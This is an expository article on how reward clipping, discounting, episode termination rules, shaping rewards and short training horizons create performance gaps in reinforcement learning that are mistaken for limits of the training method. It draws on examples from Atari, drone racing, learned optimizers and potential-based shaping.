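# When reward shaping artifacts are mistaken for limits of a training method

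## What is being judged when a training method is said to fail

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. Researchers use these methods to train game-playing programs, control robots and improve the reasoning of large language models. When they compare methods, they often conclude that one cannot plan far ahead or does not work on a certain kind of task. Each such conclusion rests on an experiment in which someone chose how to rescale the rewards, how much to discount later ones and when to stop counting them. Sometimes those choices caused the failure, and the same method succeeds when the rewards are handled differently.

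### The basic terms, on a column of five cells

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. Training changes the agent's policy, which is the rule it uses to pick actions.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with five cells in a column. The agent starts in one of the three inner cells and moves up or down until it reaches either end cell, which ends the episode (a single run). Entering the bottom cell earns a reward of 1 and every other move earns 0, so the best policy is to go down.

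The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually discounted by a factor gamma (γ), a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, an agent in the middle cell that heads straight down gets nothing on the first move and 1 on the second, for a return of 0.9. If it goes up first and then turns round, the reward comes on the fourth move, for a return of 0.9³, or 0.729. A value function gives the expected return from each state, which is 0.9 for the middle cell under the best policy. The advantage of an action is its expected return minus the state's value, which is 0 for moving down and −0.171 for moving up.

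The agent has to estimate these values from experience. It can play each episode to the end and add up what it received, which gives noisy estimates when outcomes vary a lot. Or it can bootstrap, using its own estimate for the next state in place of the rewards still to come:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the current estimate for state s, r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and η is a small step size. This lets the agent learn after every move, but any error in its estimate for s′ carries over into its estimate for s.

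Even in this toy example, the effect of a badly chosen γ can look like a limit of the learning method. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. The agent learns to step down from the lowest inner cell, but in the other two cells it values both moves at zero. If it breaks ties with a coin toss, it reaches the goal from the middle cell only two times in three. At γ = 1 it always reaches the goal, but in the middle cell and the one below it, both moves now have equal value because either can still lead to the full reward. With the same coin toss, it needs eight moves on average from the middle cell, when the shortest path takes two. At γ = 0.9 it goes straight down to the goal. An observer who saw only the agent trained at γ = 0 might well report that the learning method cannot look two moves ahead.

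Two methods come up often in arguments about language models. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), makes actions with a positive advantage more likely while limiting how far the policy can move in one update. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in practice PPO relies on a learned value function and generalized advantage estimation (GAE). Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), needs no value function because it samples several answers to the same question and scores each against the others.

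### Four layers under one verdict

"PPO fails on this task" sounds like a statement about PPO. It covers at least four things:

- The task score is the measure by which people judge the finished policy, such as the share of episodes that reach the bottom cell, the points in a game or the share of mathematics problems solved.
- The environment reward is the number that the environment returns at each step. It may already part company with the score. In the column, a reward of 1 at the goal tracks the success rate exactly, but without a discount it carries no information about speed.
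- The processed reward is what remains after the researchers' code has clipped the environment reward (cut it off at a minimum and a maximum), rescaled it or shaped it. Shaping adds an extra reward at each step to guide learning.
- The estimator turns processed rewards into changes of the policy. It may use full returns or bootstrapped ones, a learned value function or a comparison within a group.

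Shaping can go wrong, as in Murphy's example of a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. One form, potential-based shaping, rules this out. Discounting is also part of the processing, because it determines how much a late reward counts. The training objective is the quantity that the algorithm maximizes after this processing, and it is often not the task score. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observe that many agents optimize a handcrafted substitute, chosen because it makes learning easier.

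Standard GRPO combines a group-relative estimate of the advantage with the same kind of policy loss that PPO uses, so a bad result for GRPO might come from either part. *OR Else* (2026) treats the two as separate design choices, and its experiments keep the group-relative advantages and replace only the loss. The word "clipping" also causes some confusion, because PPO clips the ratio between an action's new and old probability, not the reward.

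### Artifact and limit

A reward artifact is a performance gap that disappears when the handling of the reward changes but the method and the task scoring do not. In the column example, raising γ from 0 to 0.9 eliminates the failures from the middle cell, with the same learning rule and with success rate still the measure. A limit of the method is a gap that remains under every reasonable handling of the reward. For example, if a method could only produce policies that move up half the time, those policies would reach the bottom from the middle cell in half of all episodes, whatever the rewards in the cells.

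Showing that a failure is a reward shaping artifact takes less evidence than showing that it is a limit of the training method. One rerun that handles the reward differently and closes the gap is enough to establish an artifact, but establishing a limit takes more than one, because someone may always propose another way of handling the reward. The claim of a limit gets stronger only as reasonable alternatives fail.

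Poor tuning can also cause a performance gap, even when neither reward shaping nor a limit of the method is responsible. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, describes one group's report that its method, SimPLe, beat an older one called Rainbow on Atari video games when training data was scarce. A second group then showed that Rainbow was significantly stronger when properly tuned. Castro also cites work that improved another well-known method considerably just by switching the optimizer, the routine that adjusts the network's weights. The earlier verdicts were unfair to the older methods for reasons unrelated to reward handling. Researchers therefore have to rule out poor tuning as well before they call a gap a limit of the method.

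It also matters that only one layer changes at a time. Hessel and colleagues took an agent with settings designed for Atari games and ran it, without retuning, on 28 simulated physical control tasks. On average, it did much worse than an agent that used the same basic learning algorithm but replaced the fixed settings with adaptive components. The adaptive agent also beat, in aggregate, a related agent that other researchers had tuned for those tasks. Someone who saw only the Atari-style agent's results could have wrongly concluded that the algorithm was bad at physical control. The experiment shows that the algorithm can do well on these tasks, but not how much of the gap came from the reward, because the two agents differed in discounting, reward scaling, how long they repeated each action, and how they processed observations. Hessel and colleagues note that when a tuned algorithm fails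 in a new domain, it can be unclear whether the built-in settings are wrong or the algorithm itself lacks something important.

### The layers in the Atari benchmark

Castro argues that researchers describe their algorithms in clean mathematical terms and then test them through software whose options change the problem in ways that are easy to miss. The main example is the Arcade Learning Environment, where agents play dozens of games written for the Atari 2600 console. It became the field's standard test after 2015, when the deep Q-network (DQN), which combines bootstrapped value learning with a neural network, reached human-level play in many of the games.

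In these games the task score and the environment reward agree. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual score as the undiscounted sum of rewards over an episode, and *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the reward at each frame as the increase in points. Any difference between the training objective and the score therefore comes from how the rewards are processed for training. Points may not be the right thing to measure, however. Machado and colleagues warn that an agent can collect them in a loop of small rewards and ignore what human players would consider the goal of the game.

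Reward clipping is the clearest example. Points differ so much from game to game that DQN's designers clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, which let them use one learning rate for all the games. Castro points out that the agent then can't distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1000. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) showed how this affects behaviour in Ms. Pac-Man, where a ghost is worth far more than a pellet, up to 1600 points. When they trained Double DQN, a close relative of DQN, with clipped rewards, the agent valued ghosts no more than pellets. When they removed the clipping and adaptively rescaled the learning targets instead, the same method produced an agent that hunted ghosts and scored higher. Treating the clipped agent's failure to favour ghosts as a weakness of Double DQN would have been a reward artifact by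 the definition above.

In Time Pilot, by contrast, the clipped agent finished with more points, even though its objective matched the game's score less closely. The unclipped agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earned many points and advanced it to the next level, while the clipped agent fired at anything that moved. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the result partly to the discount. At γ = 0.99, both agents took account only of rewards within the next dozen or so seconds, so the unclipped agent had little reason to prefer the safer strategy that earned more points later.

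Removing reward processing does not give a neutral test of a method. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) reports that a single agent trained on 57 games reached a median of about 60% of human performance with clipped rewards and close to 0% with raw ones. Atari agents also train with a discount that the game score lacks. Machado and colleagues report that this generally improves performance because it discourages agents from putting off scoring. When Hessel and colleagues trained an agent on undiscounted returns, which match the score exactly, it did very poorly across the benchmark, although it beat Rainbow and another leading agent at bowling. Someone who insisted on training with the true objective could have mistaken such results for evidence that the method cannot play Atari games.

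Castro's complaint about discounting is mostly about reporting. The optimal policy depends on γ, so two runs of one algorithm with different discounts optimize for different policies, and mathematics alone cannot determine which is better. Castro recommends that authors report the training discount, or all of them if they used several, separately from the evaluation discount. The training discount may differ between methods, but the evaluation discount must be the same for all of them, and for Atari it would normally be 1. Readers can then see whether a method was trained on one objective and evaluated on another.

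The third setting is whether a training episode ends when the player loses a life or when the game is over. Many Atari games give the player several lives. The designers of DQN ended each training episode at the loss of a life, to teach the agent to avoid dying, but still scored it on whole games. This strongly affects learning because algorithms take the value after a terminal state to be 0, as Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gymnasium*. An agent that loses a life therefore learns as if it could earn no more reward, even when it has lives left. Machado and colleagues recommended ending episodes only when the game is over, partly because earlier work had found that the life-loss rule could hurt performance. Researchers never settled on one rule, and *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) lists DQN, Rainbow and IQN as all training on the first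 life and testing on the full game.

Today, whether the life-loss rule is used may depend on which software a researcher installs. Castro found that the rule is off by default in two popular libraries, Dopamine and Gymnasium, and on by default in two others, CleanRL and StableBaselines3. In Castro's runs with DQN, it had a large effect on the results. *Dopamine* (2018), an earlier paper by Castro, Moitra and colleagues, found a dramatic difference for some agents but a smaller one for DQN. The size of the effect therefore seems to vary with the method and the game, which makes methods harder to compare. In an intermediate version of the rule, the agent receives a terminal signal when it loses a life but plays on. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) tested this version and concluded that results with and without it are not comparable.

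Settings like these can change which method ranks higher. In the game Seaquest, Castro and colleagues found that a method called C51 led by a wide margin with each method's published settings, while another method, IQN, led from early on with shared defaults. The shared defaults ended episodes differently, but they also added randomness to the controls and changed how much the agents explored, so we cannot attribute the reversal to reward handling. Still, the reversal shows that a claim that C51 beats IQN means little unless it specifies the settings.

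A reader can check such a claim layer by layer, first comparing the training objective with the task score, then examining any shaping reward, how episodes end, the discount, and the scale and normalization of the rewards. If the gap remains, the next step is to look for a comparison that changes one of these at a time and keeps everything else the same. Only then does it make sense to consider whether the method has reached a limit.

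## Comparing the training objective with the score: final result or running total

The first check is to compare what the algorithm maximized during training with what people measured afterwards. A mismatch is easy to miss when both are based on the same quantity. A researcher may care only about its final value, while the algorithm maximizes its running total over every step. A method that is good at maximizing the total can then finish with a mediocre result and look weaker than it is.

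### Three forms of objective

Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems over time, has long had names for the possibilities. Let x(t) be the state at time t, u(t) the control applied at that time, and T the end time.

- A terminal objective, or Mayer problem, depends only on where the system ends up: J = φ(x(T)).
- An integrated objective, or Lagrange problem, adds up a quantity along the way: J = ∫₀ᵀ ℓ(x(t), u(t)) dt.
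- A mixed objective, or Bolza problem, has both parts: J = ∫₀ᵀ ℓ(x(t), u(t)) dt + φ(x(T)).

Control engineers usually treat J as a cost and minimize it, while reinforcement learning (RL) researchers maximize a reward, which only changes the sign. *Agile Robotics* (Song and Scaramuzza, 2024) writes the general robot control problem in the mixed form. *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control* (Powell, 2019) gives the version for discrete time steps, a sum of losses plus a loss for the final state. Some objectives in quantum control are purely terminal. *Comparing, Optimising and Benchmarking Quantum Control Algorithms in a Unifying Programming Framework* (Machnes, Sander and colleagues, 2010) judged each sequence of control pulses only by how closely the system's final state matched a target. It left out running costs, but noted that this was no limitation in principle.

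One can rewrite each form as either of the others. To turn an integrated objective into a terminal one, add a counter to the state that starts at 0 and grows at the rate ℓ. Its value at time T is the integral. To go the other way, use the fact that a final value equals the starting value plus all the changes in between:

φ(x_T) = φ(x_0) + Σ [φ(x_t) − φ(x_{t−1})], summed over t = 1 to T

The starting value is fixed, so maximizing the sum of the changes is the same as maximizing the final value.

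In practice the choice still matters. An agent that receives its whole reward at the end has to work out which of its many actions earned it. A controller that plans only twenty steps ahead ignores a terminal cost fifty steps away but responds to changes within those twenty steps. Researchers also often skip the exact conversion. To give feedback at every step on a task with a terminal score, they may reward the current quality at each step, which is a different problem with a different best policy.

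Suppose a task lasts ten steps, and the quality of the current solution is measured from 0 to 1 and starts at 0. Policy A reaches 0.9 at the first step and stays there. Policy B stays at 0.5 for the first nine steps and reaches 1.0 at the tenth.

| Objective | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of quality over ten steps | 9.0 | 5.5 |
| Final quality | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Sum of changes in quality | 0.9 | 1.0 |

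An algorithm that maximizes the running total will choose A and lose to B on a test of final quality. A better optimizer will lose more reliably, while a weaker one that happened to find B would do better on the test. Adding a bonus for final quality fixes this only if the bonus is large. With a weight w on final quality, A earns 9 + 0.9w and B earns 5.5 + w, so B earns more only when w exceeds 35.

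The running total is sometimes the right objective. If quality means how comfortable a heating system keeps a room, policy A is better, and rewarding only the last step would be a mistake.

Powell applies the same distinction to the learning process itself. In a final-reward problem, a researcher has a budget of N experiments, and only the design chosen at the end counts:

maximize over π: E[F(x^{π,N}, Ŵ)]

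Here π is the search strategy, x^{π,N} is the design it has reached after N experiments, and Ŵ stands for the random conditions of the final test. In a cumulative-reward problem, the learner has to experiment in the field, where every outcome counts:

maximize over π: E[Σ F(X^π(S^n), W^{n+1})], summed over n = 0 to N − 1

S^n is what the learner knows after n experiments, X^π(S^n) is what it tries next, and W^{n+1} is the new information that follows.

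When a robot learns in a simulator, the goal is usually a high final reward, meaning the reward the finished policy earns, because simulated crashes do no damage. Ranking algorithms by average reward over the whole training run favours those that improve quickly early on, even if users will deploy only the finished policy. Powell argues that final reward is the right objective for choosing the best learning algorithm, and that researchers have almost universally overlooked it.

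### Paying for progress

The last row of the table points to a remedy. If the reward at each step is the change in quality, policy A earns 0.9 at the first step and nothing afterwards. Policy B earns 0.5 at the first step and another 0.5 at the last. The agent still gets feedback along the way, but it can't collect again and again for the same achievement. (With a discount, the cancellation needs a correction, which the next section explains.)

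Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, compared the two kinds of payment in agents that work through a series of images. In one type of task, the agent reads text in one image after another and later has to identify the image that contained a certain word. By then the image is out of view, so the agent must have saved the word together with its source. The researchers divided each task into subgoals, some of which depend on others. After every action, a program checks which subgoals the agent has met with valid evidence. The reward for action t is

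r_t = Φ_t − Φ_{t−1} − e_t/|V|

where Φ_t is the share of subgoals met so far (with some partial credit for retrieving saved records), |V| is the number of subgoals, and e_t is 1 if the action was faulty and 0 otherwise. Over an episode, the progress terms add up to final progress minus initial progress. An agent that loses a subgoal and regains it gets nothing for the round trip.

The alternative is to give Φ_t itself as the reward after every action. In an episode of ten actions, a subgoal met at action 2 would then count nine times, and a correct answer at action 10 only once. The penalty for errors would also have less effect. It equals the value of one average subgoal, so if it stayed the same, an agent that had already met two subgoals would still receive a positive net reward after a faulty action.

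Chen and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model with each reward, using the same training budget and update rule. Their strictest score counts an episode as complete only if the agent meets every subgoal, including the final answer. On 500 test episodes, the model completed 25.8% when trained with rewards for changes in progress and 22.6% when trained with rewards for the level of progress. The 95% interval for the difference is 1.0 to 5.6 percentage points. On a separate set of 200 episodes, the figures were 15.5% and 12.0%.

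A third model, trained with no progress reward, completed 23.8% of the 500 episodes, more than the model rewarded for the level but ten episodes fewer than the model rewarded for changes. Without the result for changes, a reader could have concluded that rewarding intermediate steps does not help visual agents, mistaking a reward artifact for a limit of the method. The advantage of rewarding changes over giving no progress reward is less certain, because the difference is only ten episodes and the model without progress rewards met the highest average share of subgoals on that test set (54.1% against 51.8%).

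A reward that exactly matches the score can still produce a lower score than one that doesn't. Chen and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with standard GRPO, rewarding only a correct final answer. It answered 58.0% of the questions correctly, while the full ViStep-RL method reached 67.5%. Part of the difference came from the update rule, which in ViStep-RL credits individual actions instead of whole episodes. When the researchers kept that rule fixed and changed only the reward, strict completion rose from 53.5% to 60.0%. The best policy under the reward should also be the best under the score, but the agent needs enough feedback to find that policy.

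### Drone racing: separating the method from the objective

In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) investigated why RL was beating optimal control at drone racing. Their study is a good model for finding out whether a gap comes from the method or from its objective. The task is to fly a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) through a series of gates in order and in the shortest possible time.

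Optimal control uses an explicit mathematical model of the drone to compute its commands. In the usual form, model predictive control (MPC), the controller plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first command and then plans again. RL trains a neural network in simulation beforehand, in this case with a version of PPO. No controller can solve the full minimum-time problem fast enough to fly by it, and lap time alone gives an RL agent too little feedback, so both approaches use a substitute objective:

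- Trajectory tracking minimizes Σ ‖x_k − x_ref,k‖_Q + ‖u_k − u_ref,k‖_R. This is the drone's deviation from a precomputed fastest flight, in both its state x and its commands u, with Q and R as weights.
- Contouring control minimizes Σ (‖e_k‖_Q + ‖ω_k‖_R) − ρθ_N. Here e is the distance from a reference path, ω is the drone's rotation rate, θ_N is how far along the path it gets within the planning horizon, and ρ sets how much that progress counts.
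- Gate progress maximizes ‖g_k − p_{k−1}‖ − ‖g_k − p_k‖ − b‖ω_k‖ at each step. This is the reduction in distance between the drone's position p and the centre of the next gate g, minus a small penalty for rotation. A collision costs 10 points and finishing the race earns 10.

Tracking is an integrated objective and contouring is a mixed one. Gate progress rewards change, as in ViStep-RL, so the rewards between gates add up to the distance closed. This gives a slow lap and a fast lap roughly the same undiscounted total for progress. The incentive to fly fast must come mostly from the discount and the limit on episode length, since a faster drone passes more gates before the episode ends. Song and colleagues call gate progress a task-level objective, and it is closer to the task than following a reference flight, but it is still a shaped substitute for lap time.

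The experiment compared RL using gate progress with optimal control using the other two objectives. All three methods used the same simple model of the drone for planning or training. Each was then tested on that model, in a more realistic simulation and on a real drone. The tests in simulation used 50 random starting positions.

| Test | Trajectory tracking (MPC) | Contouring control (MPC) | Gate progress (RL) |
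|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% success | 5.14 s, 100% success |
| Realistic simulation | 0% success | 5.34 s, 20% success | 5.26 s, 100% success |
| Real drone | 0% success | 5.54 s, 50% success | 5.35 s, 85% success |

When the drone matched the planner's model, tracking gave the fastest laps and RL the slowest. Once the drone behaved differently, tracking failed completely. A time-optimal plan uses all the available thrust, leaving none for corrections. In earlier work, researchers had tracked a plan with a lower thrust limit and succeeded every time, but with laps of 6.12 seconds. An expert had also tuned contouring control to fly reliably in the real world, at 5.8 seconds a lap.

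The table alone doesn't show what causes the gap, because RL differs from the other two in both method and objective. So Song and colleagues ran two more comparisons.

They first gave both methods the same objective by training an RL policy to track the reference flight with exactly the cost that MPC used. On average, RL tracked the flight less accurately than MPC in both simulations, though it still matched the best lap time of 4.9 seconds in the simple one. Both methods got worse in the realistic simulation, where MPC's results were more consistent. RL was therefore no better than MPC at optimizing this objective.

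They then kept the RL algorithm fixed and trained it once to track the reference and once to maximize gate progress. They left out the random variation of the drone's physical parameters that RL training could use in the main experiment, because it makes a policy more robust. Both policies flew well in the simple simulation. In the realistic one, the tracking policy failed, while the gate-progress policy passed every gate and kept its lap times low. It had learned to fly closer to the centre of the gates, which left more room for error.

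Song and colleagues concluded that RL won because it had a better objective, even though it was not the better optimizer. Their experiments support this for RL. Someone who had trained RL only on the tracking cost might have reported that it can't cope with an inaccurate model, mistaking a reward artifact for a limit of RL.

### Is optimal control's disadvantage an artifact or a limit?

Song and colleagues ran three of the four possible combinations of two methods and two objectives. They left out optimal control with gate progress because, in their account, classic optimal control methods cannot optimize that objective, which is nonlinear and nonconvex (it can have many separate local optima).

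One can read the gap as an artifact of the objective. MPC did at least as well as RL when both had the same objective, so the result gives no reason to call optimal control a weaker way of optimizing. One can also read the gap as a limit of optimal control, because the range of objectives a method can handle is part of the method. Song and Scaramuzza took this second view a year later, writing that optimal control needs a smooth and differentiable loss, which forces engineers to split the task into planning and tracking. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) adds that MPC needs an accurate model of the drone, and that the computation required in flight often restricts it to relatively short horizons.

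Under the definition used so far, a weakness is a limit of the training method only if it persists under every reasonable way of handling the reward. Researchers in model-based control have since tried several such ways.

The most direct reply came from Zhao, Guan and Li (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing*. They used the gate-progress objective in model predictive path integral control (MPPI), a model-based controller that tries out many random command sequences on its model and combines them, giving more weight to those that score well. MPPI needs no derivatives, so the objective can be discontinuous. With the same drone model and parameters, gate progress performed about as well as tracking and contouring, or better. A model-based controller can therefore use this objective in real time.

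This result also raises some doubt about how much the objective explains. If the objective accounted for the whole gap in 2023, we would expect gate progress to win clearly inside MPPI as well, but "rivalled or exceeded" is a weaker finding. The experiment also compared objectives within one controller, so it does not show whether that controller would keep up with an RL policy.

*MPCC++* (2024), an improved version of contouring control, closed the gap in another way. It still measures progress along a centre line, but adds constraints that keep the drone from hitting the gates and a learned correction for effects that the basic model leaves out, such as aerodynamics. It matched the lap times of the best RL policy in simulation and in real flights, and had a 100% success rate in the real world. Because the model and the constraints changed too, we cannot attribute the improvement to the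 objective. But the result shows that a controller can match RL's lap times while following a reference. *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (2025) describes contouring methods as more consistent than RL over repeated real flights, with comparable lap times.

*Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) examined a related task, in which a quadrotor with a fixed arm has to move the arm's tip along a set path. It found that earlier comparisons had often favoured RL by giving it better access to the objective that defined the task, to representative data for tuning, and to information about the path ahead. Each of these advantages could lead to a wrong conclusion about which type of controller was better.

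These replies make it hard to call the 2023 gap a limit of optimal control as a whole. They still leave a narrower limit on solvers that depend on smooth costs. How much that limit matters depends partly on what counts as optimal control. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026), a set of lecture notes, puts MPPI in the part on model predictive control, before the part on RL. Under that classification, optimal control can use gate progress. It is still unclear whether the objective alone would have closed the gap.

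The ranking also depends on what the score includes. *Perception-Aware Time-Optimal Planning for Quadrotor Waypoint Flight* (2026) notes that RL often needs extensive retraining and tuning for each new track, which a lap time on one track does not reflect. But Song and colleagues trained their racing policy in minutes on an ordinary workstation, while computing the reference flight for trajectory tracking took hours.

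### Learned optimizers and the short horizon

Research on learned optimizers shows what can happen to a "fundamental" problem over eight years. An optimizer's most important setting is usually the learning rate, the size of each adjustment it makes to a neural network's weights. In meta-optimization, researchers train the optimizer's settings instead of choosing them by hand. They run the optimizer for some number of steps, measure the network's loss (its error on the training data), and adjust the settings to reduce it. This takes a lot of computation because every change to the settings requires another training run, so researchers typically used runs of a few hundred steps and hoped that the results would carry over to much longer ones.

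*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) examined a training objective that scored only the final loss but measured it too early. The first test was an artificial problem in 1,000 dimensions that could be analysed exactly. The loss was quadratic, much steeper in some directions than in others, and the optimizer received noisy information about its slope. One learning-rate schedule minimized the loss one step ahead at each step, while another minimized the loss at step 250. The first ended with an expected loss of 63.86 and the second with 4.25. Even the best constant settings did better than the one-step schedule, at 42.19.

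Noise makes the weights jitter in the steep directions. Lowering the learning rate reduces the jitter, so the loss drops at once, but it also slows progress along the shallow directions, where most of the remaining improvement lies. The long-horizon schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps, during which the loss in the steep directions hardly fell, and only then reduced it. Like policy B in the ten-step example, it had mediocre intermediate results but a better final one. The bias occurs only with both noise and a mixture of steep and shallow directions. In the version without noise, looking one step ahead worked just as well.

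Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in a small network that learned to recognize handwritten digits. They tuned separate learning-rate schedules for runs of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps, then used each to train the network for 20,000 steps. The schedule tuned for 100 steps ended with a training loss more than a thousand times higher than the one tuned for 20,000, although the difference in classification errors was smaller.

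They had deliberately given the meta-optimizer far more computing power than would be practical, so that they could blame any failure on the objective and not on a poor search. They also warned against relying on a poor search to hide the problem, because a weak meta-optimizer might get stuck at settings that happen to work well, and a better one would then make the results worse.

The paper called short-horizon bias "a fundamental problem" for scaling up meta-optimization. This claim concerned objectives that do not correct for the bias, though a hasty reader could take it as a verdict on learned optimizers in general. Wu and colleagues saw grounds for optimism, since reducing the noise or evening out the steepness might make short horizons safe.

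Four years later, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, dealt with the problem by paying for longer runs. VeLO is an optimizer that is itself a small neural network. Its developers trained it on a wide range of tasks, using about 4,000 TPU-months of computing (a TPU is Google's AI chip), and ran each task to completion before judging the result. This let them choose between two objectives:

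average loss: (1/N) Σ ℓ_t, summed over t = 1 to N

final loss: ℓ_N

Most earlier work had trained optimizers to minimize the average loss over a run. Metz and colleagues report that optimizers trained to minimize the final loss instead brought models to lower losses. With these optimizers, however, the loss might level off or even rise partway through a run, so a researcher who stopped halfway, or who judged the run by its average loss, could easily underrate the optimizer.

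Without any tuning, VeLO trained faster than the standard optimizer Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 tasks in a benchmark. It was more than four times as fast on about half of them. These results do not isolate the effect of the final-loss objective, because VeLO also used far more compute and tasks than its predecessors. They do show that learned optimizers could work well for more than a few hundred steps.

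VeLO still had a limited horizon, though a different one. Its training included runs of up to 200,000 steps, and its advantage over other optimizers shrank as runs approached and passed that length. It also did worse on models with more than about 500 million parameters. Another drawback of aiming at the final result is that VeLO has to be told in advance when the run will end. Continuing a finished run without adjusting the planned length was the worst of the methods tried in 52% of tests.

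Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, argue that the training of learned optimizers is still biased towards short runs. Each practice run usually starts from a fresh network, so the optimizer gets more training than it needs on the early steps, which it soon handles well, and too little on the later ones, where it tends to fail. Their method saves the network at the point in a run where its loss was lowest and starts some later runs from there. This made training unstable, so they also had the learned optimizer imitate an established one at first, then gradually phased out the imitation.

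The method took less than seven hours on a single Nvidia H100 or equivalent chip. One of the resulting optimizers beat well-tuned versions of AdamW and Muon, two leading hand-designed optimizers, at training language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. Huang and colleagues got these gains while still using a sum of losses over all steps, not the final loss, as the task objective. In their tests, the imitation kept training stable, and the restarts brought further improvement on long runs.

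At 1.3 billion parameters, Muon still reached the lowest loss. The remaining short-horizon problem could explain this, but so could the difference in size, because the learned optimizer was trained only on tiny image-recognition networks with a single layer of 32 units.

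## Testing whether a shaping reward changes the best policy

An agent rewarded for changes in progress can earn the same reward repeatedly unless each step back subtracts what the step forward added. Researchers sometimes leave out that penalty. Suppose an agent is three steps from a goal, with γ = 0.9. It receives a reward of 1 for arriving, and the researchers add a shaping reward of 1 for every step towards the goal, with no penalty for steps away from it.

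- Going straight to the goal earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.52.
- Stepping forward and back for ever earns 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26.

The best policy under this reward earns slightly more, 5.74, by walking to the cell next to the goal and then stepping back and forth there. An agent that learns this policy perfectly has a success rate of zero. An observer who saw only the success rate would conclude that the method cannot train an agent to reach a goal three steps away.

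Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The agent gained reward whenever it headed for the goal and lost nothing when it turned back, so it kept circling its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

### Potential-based shaping

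In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of shaping that makes such loops unprofitable. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. On each move from s to s′, the agent then receives the task reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that, for any environment and task reward, a policy is optimal with this shaping reward if and only if it is optimal without it. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, traces this half of the result to work by Porteus in 1975.

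The proof adds up the shaping rewards along a route through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and the same happens at every later state. After T moves, only two terms remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first term shrinks to zero if the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded. Every policy then gets the same total from shaping, −Φ(s₀). The policy doesn't choose the starting state, so shaping can't change how policies rank. Klassen adds that a nearly optimal policy for the shaped task is also nearly optimal for the original one.

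In the three-step example, a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal, which gives values of −3, −2, −1 and 0. The shaping rewards for the three moves forward are then 1.2, 1.1 and 1. The shaping reward for moving back is −0.7 from two steps away and −0.8 from one step away.

| Policy | Goal reward only | Plus 1 per step towards the goal | Plus potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
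| Straight to the goal | 0.81 | 3.52 | 3.81 |
| Forward and back for ever | 0 | 5.26 | 3.00 |

Potential-based shaping adds exactly 3 to both policies, so going straight keeps its lead of 0.81.

This suggests a quick check for any shaping reward, which is to compare its discounted total along two routes from the same starting state, leaving out the task reward. In the faulty version, the total is 2.71 for the straight route and 5.26 for the loop. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proved that, in tasks that never end, a bounded shaping reward comes from a bounded potential exactly when all routes from the same start have equal totals. (A goal that ends the task counts as a state that the agent never leaves and where it earns no more reward.) One pair of routes with unequal totals therefore rules out the potential-based form.

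### What the converse claims

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. As Parr (2024) summarizes it in *Shaping*, any shaping reward that is not potential-based changes the best policy in at least one task. That task may not be the one a researcher is working on, so the converse does not mean that all such shaping is harmful, though it is easy to misread that way.

The faulty bonus is harmless in some versions of the example. If the goal is worth 10 instead of 1, going straight earns 10.81, more than any loop. But if γ then rises to 0.99, looping earns more again, and the goal would have to be worth about 49 to prevent that.

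The original proof assumed that the designer knew nothing about which moves the environment allows. Jenner and colleagues showed that even if the designer knows that certain moves are impossible, potential-based shaping is still the only kind that is safe for every task reward and every environment where those moves are impossible. Their proof assumes that whenever two different states could come next, the agent could have a separate action for each.

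Knowing something about the task reward allows other safe forms of shaping. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADOPS, a method that uses estimates of how much task reward each action will bring. ADOPS corrects the shaping reward only where that reward would make a worse action look better or a best action look worse. Forbes, Wang and colleagues also proved that some shaping rewards that no potential of the usual kind can produce still preserve the best policies.

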